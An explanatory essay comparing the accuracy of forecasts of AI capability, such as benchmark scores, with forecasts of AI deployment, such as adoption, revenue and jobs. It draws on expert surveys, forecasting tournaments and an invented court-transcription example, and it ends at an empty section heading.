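# Why forecasts of AI deployment err differently from forecasts of AI capability

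## What separates a forecast of AI capability from a forecast of AI deployment?

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) often mix what AI systems can do with what people will do with them. A capability forecast is a dated prediction that an AI system will be able to do a task, or reach a score, under stated test conditions, such as "An AI system will score 90% on this medical exam by 2028." Many capability forecasts concern benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems on which researchers score AI systems. A deployment forecast is a dated prediction about real use, such as the opening of a service, the share of trips or medical scans that use AI, revenue, or an effect on jobs. For example, the forecast "A quarter of British hospitals will use AI to write up patient notes by 2028" could prove wrong even if every model on the market passed the medical exam.

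*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), traces much confusion about AI timelines to mixing up three events. These are when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when people build it into widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effects. So a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

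The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, building a new language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Each step needs its own measure. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan pairs methods with benchmarks, products with uplift studies (experiments on how much a tool helps its users), early adoption with surveys, and organisations' later adaptation with economic indicators. A benchmark score is therefore poor evidence for or against a forecast about jobs.

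### From a test to a changed job

Delay can enter at several points, so anyone who wants to score forecasts needs a finer division. Six stages lead from a demonstration to a change in employment:

1. Researchers show the capability in a test.
2. A company makes the system reliable enough to sell.
3. Regulators, courts or professional bodies permit its use.
4. Somebody offers it to the public.
5. A large share of the people who could use it do so.
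6. Its use changes jobs.

A capability forecast predicts only how a system will perform on a test. Reliability falls near the border between capability and deployment, because it is a property of the system but a test rarely covers everything that comes up in real use. A system with a high average score may fail in unusual situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Engineers call these failures the long tail. After signing a contract, buyers still face integration cost, which is the money, time and reorganisation needed, beyond the system's price, to fit it into existing work. Everett Rogers, whose theory of how innovations spread underlies much of this literature, divided adoption into knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) draws from his work the finding that most failures come during implementation and confirmation,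 after the decision to adopt. An announcement that a hospital or a bank has bought an AI system is weak evidence that anybody there uses it.

The delay between stages varies widely by field. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants reached widespread use among software developers within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power. They doubt the gap will be that long for AI, because companies can distribute software almost instantly.

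### One sentence, six questions

The invented forecast "AI will soon replace court transcribers", dated January 2027, is too vague to score. It becomes checkable if "court transcribers" means the certified reporters who produce the official written record in one American state, and "soon" means "by the end of 2029". Each stage then yields a yes-or-no question. The outcomes below are also invented and are given as of the end of 2040. The timing error is the actual year minus the forecast year, so a positive number means the event came later than forecast.

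| Stage | Question, with the deadline 31 December 2029 | Invented outcome | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown in a test | Does a system make no more word errors than certified reporters on a published set of 100 hours of recorded hearings? | 2027 | −2 |
| Reliable enough to sell | Does a company sell trial transcripts with a guaranteed maximum error rate and no human checking? | 2029 | 0 |
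| Permitted | Do the state's rules accept a machine transcript as the official record for an appeal? | 2031 | +2 |
| Offered to the public | Can any party to a civil trial in the state order one? | 2032 | +3 |
| Widely used | Do machine transcripts make up more than half of those filed in the state in a year? | 2037 | +8 |
| Changing jobs | Has the number of certified reporters in the state's courts fallen below half its 2026 level? | Not by the end of 2040 | At least +12 |

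In 2030 the forecaster could cite the test and the product as evidence that the prediction came true, while a fully booked court reporter could say that it failed. The forecaster would be right about capability and product availability, and the court reporter would be right about deployment.

The stages can also occur out of order, as they did in a real court case in Texas. In *In re Patrick Hughey* (2026), the Supreme Court of Texas ruled in December that a certified stenographer need not prepare the transcript of a deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial) when the parties have recorded it by other means. The dispute concerned Skribe.ai, a service that turns video into text with the help of a human transcriptionist. The company was already selling transcripts, without clear permission, when a trial court struck one out. The justices then permitted the method before any court had found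 it reliable, expressly leaving reliability to the trial court. An objecting party must now show that the method or the transcript is unreliable.

Reliability is hard to reduce to one number. The U.S. Senate bill *Research and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Courts Act of 2026* (2026) would have a task force report on speech-to-text systems' overall accuracy, their costs to litigants, and whether they alter the words of people with accents, dialects or speech impediments. A system could pass the invented test in the table and still do badly for those speakers. Permission also varies by place. Government Technology reports that a North Dakota proposal to send transcript work to a private vendor cites five states that already do so, and that the state's court reporters' association opposes the change.

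The question about jobs is flawed when reporters are scarce, as they are in California's courts. The California Courts Newsroom's *California Supreme Court orders electronic recording when court reporters unavailable* (2026) summarises an August ruling that trial courts must give low-income civil litigants a verbatim record, by electronic recording if no reporter is available. KALW's *California Supreme Court rules that courts must allow electronic recordings of hearings* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of the state's family law and probate cases from 2023 to 2026 went ahead without a reporter. In such a shortage, machine transcripts could spread widely without displacing anyone, and the number of reporters could halve through retirement alone. A better question would also cover vacancies and pay.

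### Measuring the miss

The five finished rows of the table have timing errors of −2, 0, +2, +3 and +8 years. The average error is +2.2 years with the signs kept and 3 years with them dropped. The signed average measures bias, the tendency of errors to fall on one side, and the unsigned average measures their size. A forecaster who is four years early as often as four years late makes large errors without bias, while one who is always two years too optimistic makes smaller errors that are all bias. A reader can correct for that steady bias by adding two years to each forecast, but can't correct for scatter this way.

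Leaving out the unfinished row makes the forecaster look better than the facts justify. Entering it at its minimum of +12 raises the signed average to about +3.8, and the final average could be higher.

Many forecasters give probabilities instead of dates, and a single probability is almost never plainly wrong. Over many questions, though, one can check calibration: about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gave 70% should happen. Calibration alone does not prove skill, because a forecaster who gives every question the same long-run average can be well calibrated but uninformative. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions, and lower is better. If Ann gives an 80% chance that the state will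 accept machine transcripts by the end of 2029, Ben gives 30%, and the state does not accept them in time, Ann scores 0.8² = 0.64 and Ben scores 0.3² = 0.09. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A log score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, works similarly but penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily, with no limit to the penalty for calling something impossible that then occurs.

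### Why a share is harder to date than a launch

The opening of a service is one event. One company decides, one regulator agrees, and a news report settles the question. A share of use is the sum of thousands of decisions, and it usually follows an S-curve: slow at first, then fast, then levelling off. *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* (2020) gives a reason for the shape. Early adopters gain an advantage, competition pushes their rivals to follow, and the incentive to join shrinks once most firms have the technology. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

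s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here s is the share at time t, K is the ceiling at which adoption levels off, r is the growth rate, and m is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) lists this curve with other classical S-curves, including Bass and Gompertz.

The ceiling, K, is hard to estimate early. Suppose machines produce 2% of a state's transcripts today and r is 0.5 a year. With a ceiling of 100%, machines reach half of all transcripts in just under eight years. With a ceiling of 60%, they take ten years, and with a ceiling of 45% they never reach half. Yet all three curves rise by between 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points in the first year, so no survey could tell them apart then. The growth rate matters as much. If r is 0.35 instead of 0.5, machines with a ceiling of 100% take eleven years to reach half instead of eight.

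Forecasters have few tested values to put into such formulas. *Toward a new AI winter* (2026) finds only a handful of quantitative models of how AI spreads, and existing studies suggest that the pattern depends heavily on the field.

Deployment is also difficult to forecast because adoption can be measured in different ways. The AI company Anthropic (2025) reported that 40% of US employees used AI at work, up from 20% two years before, and that the internet had needed about five years to reach similar rates. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found adoption concentrated in a small minority of US firms, which fits the slow early part of an S-curve. Narayanan contrasts a figure of 40% of US adults using generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) with an estimate that it took up only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. These figures do not conflict, because they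 are shares of different totals (people, firms and hours). A forecast of "40% adoption" can therefore be years early on one measure and years late on another.

### Who makes the forecast

A company target is a date that a firm announces for its own product. It is both a plan and a message to investors, customers and rivals, and the firm can work towards the date, narrow what it means by "launch", or let the date slip. An independent forecast comes from someone with no control over the outcome and nothing to sell, so the two should not be pooled. Corporate spending is an imperfect forecast for similar reasons. Sarma and colleagues treat the more than $300 billion a year that large technology firms were putting into AI infrastructure as an implicit forecast, but warn that the biggest spenders often make the boldest claims and that a firm may spend only for fear of falling behind.

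Expert surveys show how widely researchers' opinions vary, but the answers depend on how the questions are worded. In a 2023 survey, for example, researchers put human-level machines at 2047 and full automation of labour at 2116. Knowing about AI also does not make researchers good at forecasting.

Forecasting tournaments select for that other skill. Organisers write precise questions, set the criteria for judging the outcomes in advance, and score every participant. The most accurate are called superforecasters. Their record comes mostly from questions that close within a few years, and their accuracy may not carry over to more distant ones.

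Bets and prediction markets give people a financial reason to be accurate. This incentive weakens over long horizons because stakes stay locked up until the question resolves. A wealthy trader with an interest in the outcome can also move prices in a market with little trading. Forecasts can also change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that chips improve at a steady pace, which the semiconductor industry adopted as a shared schedule.

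### Three traps in any comparison

Vague wording lets a forecaster claim success at whichever stage worked out. In the transcriber sentence, "soon" and "replace" are obviously vague, but so is "AI". The Texas justices, for example, declined to decide whether Skribe's "A.I." label was accurate. But precise wording can narrow the question. A question about "human-level AI" needs concrete criteria before anyone can bet on it, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that markets give earlier dates than surveys for what looks like the same event because the narrower criteria are easier to meet.

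Forecasts that are not yet due distort the record less obviously. If ten milestones are all forecast for 2035, and five will come early and five late, a reviewer in 2026 can score only those that have already happened. All of those came early, so the forecasters look far too cautious even though they are unbiased. Short-term company targets skew the record toward lateness, because a service promised for next year can arrive at most one year early but could be ten years late. Part of any difference between long-range capability forecasts and short-range promises will therefore come from their horizons alone. A fairer comparison would include only forecasts whose dates have passed, match them by horizon, and count those still unmet as late by the time elapsed so far, which is their minimum error.

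People often cite Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, but hardly anyone quotes a dull prediction that came true on time. A collection of famous misses can therefore show how a forecast goes wrong, but not how often. Estimating how often requires lists compiled before the outcomes were known, such as the full set of questions in a survey or tournament, or every target that a company announced.

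## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability been?

Some of the earliest forecasts of AI capability were far too optimistic. The promoters of a 1954 demonstration of machine translation expected to solve the problem within three to five years. In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, an economist who helped to found the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. The theorem is harder to date, but a fair candidate is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that an automated prover settled in 1996. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, a forecast that is now at least 41 years late.

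Simon was extrapolating from only a few early successes, including a program he had built with Newell and Cliff Shaw that proved theorems in elementary logic. He was also predicting the results of his own research programme, which makes him more like a company announcing a target than an independent forecaster.

Such failures continued after the 1960s. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 29 dated claims, one per person, whose deadlines had passed by August 2026. Twelve date from 2016 or later, and most of those were right about the direction of progress but set too short a deadline or too wide a scope. Measuring how often forecasts fail requires questions fixed in advance.

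### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first large set of such questions. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. They estimated when 32 milestones would become feasible, from winning the World Series of Poker to writing a bestselling novel. Each milestone went to a random subset of 24 to 52 respondents.

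Some respondents named the years by which an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within set numbers of years. The two wordings are logically equivalent but produced different answers, so the researchers averaged over them. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. For 20 of the 32 milestones, that year fell within a decade.

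In his 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander judged which milestones AI had reached and when. The table compares his dates for eleven of them with the survey's median forecasts, counted from 2016 and rounded to the nearest year.

| Milestone | Median forecast | Reached | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2019 | Not by 2023 | At least +4 |
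| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | −1 |
| Fold laundry like a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Not by 2023 | At least +1 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2022 | Not by 2023 | At least +1 |
| Learn to sort lists of much larger numbers than in training | 2022 | 2022 | 0 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | 2024 | 2022 | −2 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 | −3 |
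| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | −3 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 | −4 |
| Explain its own moves in a game | 2026 | 2022 | −4 |
| Re-create a filmed scene from a different angle | 2028 | 2021 | −7 |

Alexander concluded that the researchers had shown no consistent bias, since six milestones arrived early and six late. (His table has eight late ones if it includes those still unreached after their forecast date.) His medians also differ from the paper's. He says the researchers forecast the history essay for 2023, which was exactly right, while the paper gives 2026. The difference probably comes from averaging the same answers in another way, but it turns an exact forecast into a three-year error. Dating the achievements is just as uncertain, and Alexander calls his grading subjective.

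The table also overrepresents milestones reached early, because it includes those not yet due in 2023 only if they had already been reached. Of its five milestones due by 2022, one came early, one on time and three late. On this fairer subset, the researchers look somewhat too optimistic.

The kind of task matters more than the overall balance of errors. In a review of the same survey on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper found that language and programming had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly. Three milestones required a robot body. Laundry was already overdue in 2023. The median forecast for assembling any LEGO set from its instructions was 2024, and nobody had done it when Alexander wrote. A two-legged robot that outruns the fastest humans over five kilometres was not due until 2028, so it can't count as late. Angry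 Birds, unlike these three, needs no robot. One likely explanation for its delay is that few well-funded laboratories ever tried it, while people who forecast that something will be feasible implicitly assume that somebody will make the effort.

Researchers' longest-range forecasts from 2023 have since produced the largest errors. The median forecast for AI matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, was 2050. For routinely proving theorems worthy of top journals, including choosing which theorems to prove, it was 2059. AI systems were proving open conjectures by 2026. Even if that does not meet the requirements to prove such theorems routinely and to choose them, the researchers were probably about thirty years too cautious.

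### The same questions six years later

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and the same definition of an expert. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than the new median forecasts and none arrived later. For eight of the nine, respondents had given less than a 10% chance that the milestone would arrive so early.

Some of these errors were about milestones that AI had already reached. A program called Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, yet respondents to the 2022 survey predicted that AI would reach that milestone in 2027. They may have assumed that the question meant something harder. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed, reached five milestones that were still unmet during the survey, and respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

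Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than estimating a date. He borrows the idea from Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts of human-level AI always seem to be about thirty years ahead. Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast dates should have stayed the same if respondents had real dates in mind, or moved six years later if they were only choosing a number of years. They moved three years later. On this reading, the 2016 forecasts looked accurate partly because "about seven years away" happened to be right for several language tasks, and the same habit produced inaccurate forecasts in 2022. The order in which AI reached the tasks also supports him, since its correlation with the order respondents expected was only 0.1 to 0.2.

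In other rounds of the survey, by contrast, forecasts moved earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from late 2019, found that researchers expected several near-term milestones sooner than before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the 2022 and 2023 surveys and finds that 21 of the 32 median forecasts moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. These forecasts are quick opinions. The 2016 questionnaire took twelve minutes, and respondents received no reward for accuracy.

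### Forecasting two benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest with better incentives. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They had to give a full probability distribution, so Steinhardt could check both their central estimates and their stated uncertainty. He describes the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

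Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, became famous. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, with free-form answers, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level. The best score on MATH in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, the best score in 2021 was 44%, the forecast for June 2022 was 57.1%, and the actual score was about 68%. Both results were in the far upper tails of the forecasters' distributions.

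The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because of when the question closed. Google published its Minerva model, which scored 50.3%, on the closing day. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the same forecast would have been too high. The timing error is a better measure. The forecasters did not expect a score above 50% until 2025, about three years after Minerva reached it.

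Forecasters outside Hypermind also underestimated progress on MATH. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution its forecasters could enter, which may have hurt them on MMLU. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, which used software without that limit. Samotsvety still gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even by 2026. Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts too bold, and when his group first released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

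Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video-recognition benchmark and somewhat slower on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether an image classifier still works after someone has altered the pictures to fool it. The fourth benchmark is the only one of the four that measures robustness, which is closer to what a buyer needs than exam scores are.

A year later, Steinhardt scored the second round in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), this time including his own forecasts. The best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, which is about what a good forecaster should expect. He ranked himself and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus joint first, followed by the AI experts in a tournament run the previous year, that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind. His success on only two questions is weak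 evidence, but he had also published his reasoning in advance, and most of the improvements he listed occurred.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The broadest test so far is a forecasting tournament held between June and October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another where they disagreed. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts had each assigned to the actual outcomes.

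| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Scored as yes-or-no questions, the four rows give the experts an average Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters about 0.82. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The same improvement in language models drove all four outcomes, so the misses are not independent and amount to rather fewer than four separate ones.

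The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to all 38 questions, on which experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and the least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Neither group was too cautious in general. Both were too optimistic about the cost and use of climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

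Although the participants were selected and motivated, individually they also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

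### Why a benchmark score can be extrapolated

Extending a trend line suits benchmark scores for four reasons. New scores appear often, because developers test almost every new model on the popular benchmarks. A computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes. Unlike adoption, scores have a known ceiling of 100%. And scores depend heavily on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which companies have increased at a fairly steady rate and plan years ahead.

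Some measures of AI capability have no ceiling and still follow a regular trend. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a human expert takes to do the tasks that AI can complete half of the time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that this task length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024, and that doubling rates are broadly similar across nine benchmark domains. Doubling every seven months is equivalent to growing by a factor of about 3.3 each year.

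A percentage score cannot keep growing at the same rate because it is capped at 100%, so forecasters usually extrapolate its log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the score. On this scale, going from 50% to 73% is the same step as going from 73% to 88%. MMLU scores of 44%, 68% and 86.4% become −0.24, 0.75 and 1.85, so the two steps are nearly equal, at 1.0 and 1.1. Anyone who had repeated the first step in the summer of 2022 would have forecast about 85% for 2023. Hypermind's median at about that time was 72.5%, which was lower than the 74.2% that Steinhardt said a combination of two already published systems would probably reach.

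The same calculation goes badly wrong for MATH. In log-odds, scores of 6.9% and 50.3% are −2.60 and 0.01, and repeating that increase gives 93% for 2023, against an actual 69.6%. A year earlier, extrapolation would have given too low a forecast. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and a straight line through its data would have predicted hardly any progress. One reader of Steinhardt's first post suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks changed soon after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That history would not have given the right number for MATH, but it would have justified a much wider forecast distribution.

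Extrapolation works best when there are several data points and the force behind the trend is likely to continue. Forecasters who set the trend aside usually guessed too low because they underestimated that force. The clearest case in the tournament is spending. Planned Obsolescence reports that both the experts and the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million, while Cotra expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025. Commenters on her post noted that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters.

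Extrapolated scores have limits as evidence, too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined the records behind such forecasts and found that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the old scale, testing rules changed, a few sources supplied many of the observations, and a system's score was rarely linked to the compute behind it. Testing rules can make a large difference. On MATH, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code scored 84.3% soon after the 2023 deadline, almost 15 points above the official record, but Steinhardt's contest did not allow calculators. Benchmarks also become less useful for forecasting as scores approach the maximum. The best models now score above 90% on MMLU, which leaves almost nothing to forecast.

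### A long-range model, and the forecasts of 2026

In a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors, Cotra used the link between compute and capability to make a far more ambitious forecast. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as able as a person, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. She then estimated when somebody would be able to afford that much computation, with a median of about 2052. Human-level AI has not arrived, so we can score the inputs to her forecast but not yet the date.

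Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) checks Cotra's forecast against more recent data. Cotra came close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computing would get cheaper, but she underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She assumed about 30% a year, and the measured rate was about 200%. Her figure came mainly from one study of image classifiers at a fixed and fairly easy level of performance, where researchers had already made most of the easy gains. She had acknowledged spending the least time on this part of the model.

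One wrong input shifted the forecast by more than a decade. Cotra's model, and Tom Davidson's later version of it, implied that effective training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. If it still had to grow by a factor of a trillion (10¹²), roughly the scale Alexander mentions, that would take 12 / log₁₀(g) years, where g is the yearly growth factor. The result is about 22 years at 3.6 and about 12 years at 10.7. When John Crox recalculated Davidson's median with the newer figures, it moved by a similar amount, from 2043 to 2030.

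Crowd forecasts have been less steady on such distant questions. On Metaculus, the forecast date for an early form of general AI started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, rose again, and dropped sharply in April 2022, when Google published a larger language model that mostly confirmed known trends. On the site's 56 yes-or-no questions about AI that Alexander cites, the crowd beat a simple base-rate formula by 0.88 points, compared with 1.25 points on the site's questions in general.

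The newest forecasts also look too low, but for a different reason. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked a standing panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. These nearly match the old trend, in which 1.5 hours doubling every seven months reaches about 3.4 by the end of December. But on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel had no obvious bias against the trend, which seems to have sped up.

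In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions for the year. Within two months she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her software engineering predictions already looked much too conservative.

*AI 2027*, a prominent scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, overestimated how much AI tools were speeding up AI research early that year. Its writers had not yet seen an experiment by METR in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. They now think that by late 2025 the tools gave roughly the boost they had assumed for the start of the year. By that estimate, the forecast was early by less than a year, and the error was about how much AI helps people at work rather than how well it scores on tests. The 2025 AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI helped to analyse in *How well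 did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, asked the same respondents about both benchmarks and revenue.

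## What happens when the same people forecast both?

The people who guessed too low on benchmarks and the executives who promised products too early were mostly different people with different incentives, so comparing them doesn't show whether deployment is harder to forecast or just attracts more biased forecasters. Asking one group both kinds of question is fairer. The organisers of the 2022 persuasion tournament only partly did this, because their questions about the spread of technology mostly concerned climate. Three other projects come closer to doing it.

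### Opposite errors on Metaculus

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, which ran them as a tournament with prize money. The questions had horizons from six months to more than six years. Open Philanthropy (2023) scored the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Some were about the best score on a benchmark. Others were about computing power, such as the total capacity of the TOP500 list of supercomputers, or the number of new papers in a subfield of machine learning. The rest were about economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies.

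Each forecast was a full probability distribution, so the analyst could see where the actual result fell within it. If a crowd is unbiased, results land evenly across its distributions, with a tenth of them above the 90th percentile and a tenth below the 10th. If it expects too little, results bunch near the top. Across all 69 questions the results were spread evenly, but only because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks, where results bunched near the top, and overestimated computing power and paper counts, where they bunched near the bottom. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but that error was small enough to be due to chance.

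When the crowd was too optimistic, it usually missed by a lot. In those cases, the true value was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the crowd had been well calibrated, the smaller miss would have been four times as common as the larger one. The crowd was also not very accurate in general. On Metaculus's log score, higher is better, and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole range gets zero. The tournament averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such numerical questions on the site.

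The analyst thought the results fit a picture in which AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while attention and real-world impact lag behind, but doubted that the questions were strong enough evidence for it. The TOP500 machines mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest lack the graphics chips used to train AI. The number of papers in a six-month window may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after. An earlier set of 34 resolved Metaculus questions, which AI safety experts had also answered, showed no bias.

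Also, none of the groups measures how many people use AI or what they use it for. Paper counts track researchers' interest, and a company's market value depends on what investors expect. The tournament is therefore weak evidence about deployment, though it is decent evidence that one crowd can be too cautious about benchmarks and too bold about other things in the same period.

### Revenue ran ahead of the forecasts

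Epoch AI reports that most of the 421 people who took the AI Digest survey came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Respondents were mainly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. If enthusiasm about AI leads people to overestimate its use, this group should have overestimated it.

| Question | Figure when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
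|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
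| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with two medians almost exact and only Cybench far off. They were good even though OpenAI's o3 model raised two of the starting scores at about the time of the survey, to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, and the organisers updated their reference figures only some weeks into it. Judging by the written explanations, some respondents disregarded the Cybench trend because the tasks looked hard, and others expected laboratories to avoid publishing a high score that might suggest their models were dangerous. Respondents guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they knew how hard laboratories worked on it. Across the four benchmarks scored in percent, the results averaged between six and seven points above the medians.

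Annualised revenue, the current rate of sales scaled up to a year, was nearly double the forecast. Respondents mistaking it for the year's total probably doesn't explain much of the gap. Of the 33 written explanations Epoch AI checked, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two referred to the full year, and the rest were too vague to classify.

An outdated starting point explains more of the shortfall. The survey's $4.7 billion baseline used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total had reached about $6.4 billion by December. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $21.8 billion from the correct starting point, still $8.6 billion too low. Actual growth was about 4.8-fold, while many respondents had extrapolated at two to three times a year.

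These respondents were unusually bullish about AI, yet they guessed barely half the true revenue figure. Revenue is a measure of deployment, so this result contradicts the simple rule that people underestimate capability and overestimate adoption. The most likely reason is that customers pay early in the adoption process, before anyone has reorganised work around the tool, and a few heavy users can add a great deal of revenue. Selling a coding assistant also needs no new vehicle or medical approval. Revenue can therefore multiply while the share of people or working hours that AI reaches rises much more slowly.

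The same respondents overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of about three, while their financial forecasts for the same year were too low. Some of those who forecast the most concern had expected job losses to alarm voters during 2025.

The survey also asked about OpenAI's own risk ratings, which depend partly on what a model can do and partly on how much it helps a person. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. Many had focused on whether models could invent new threats and neglected the other route to a high rating, meaningful help to people with only basic training.

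### Mathematics came early

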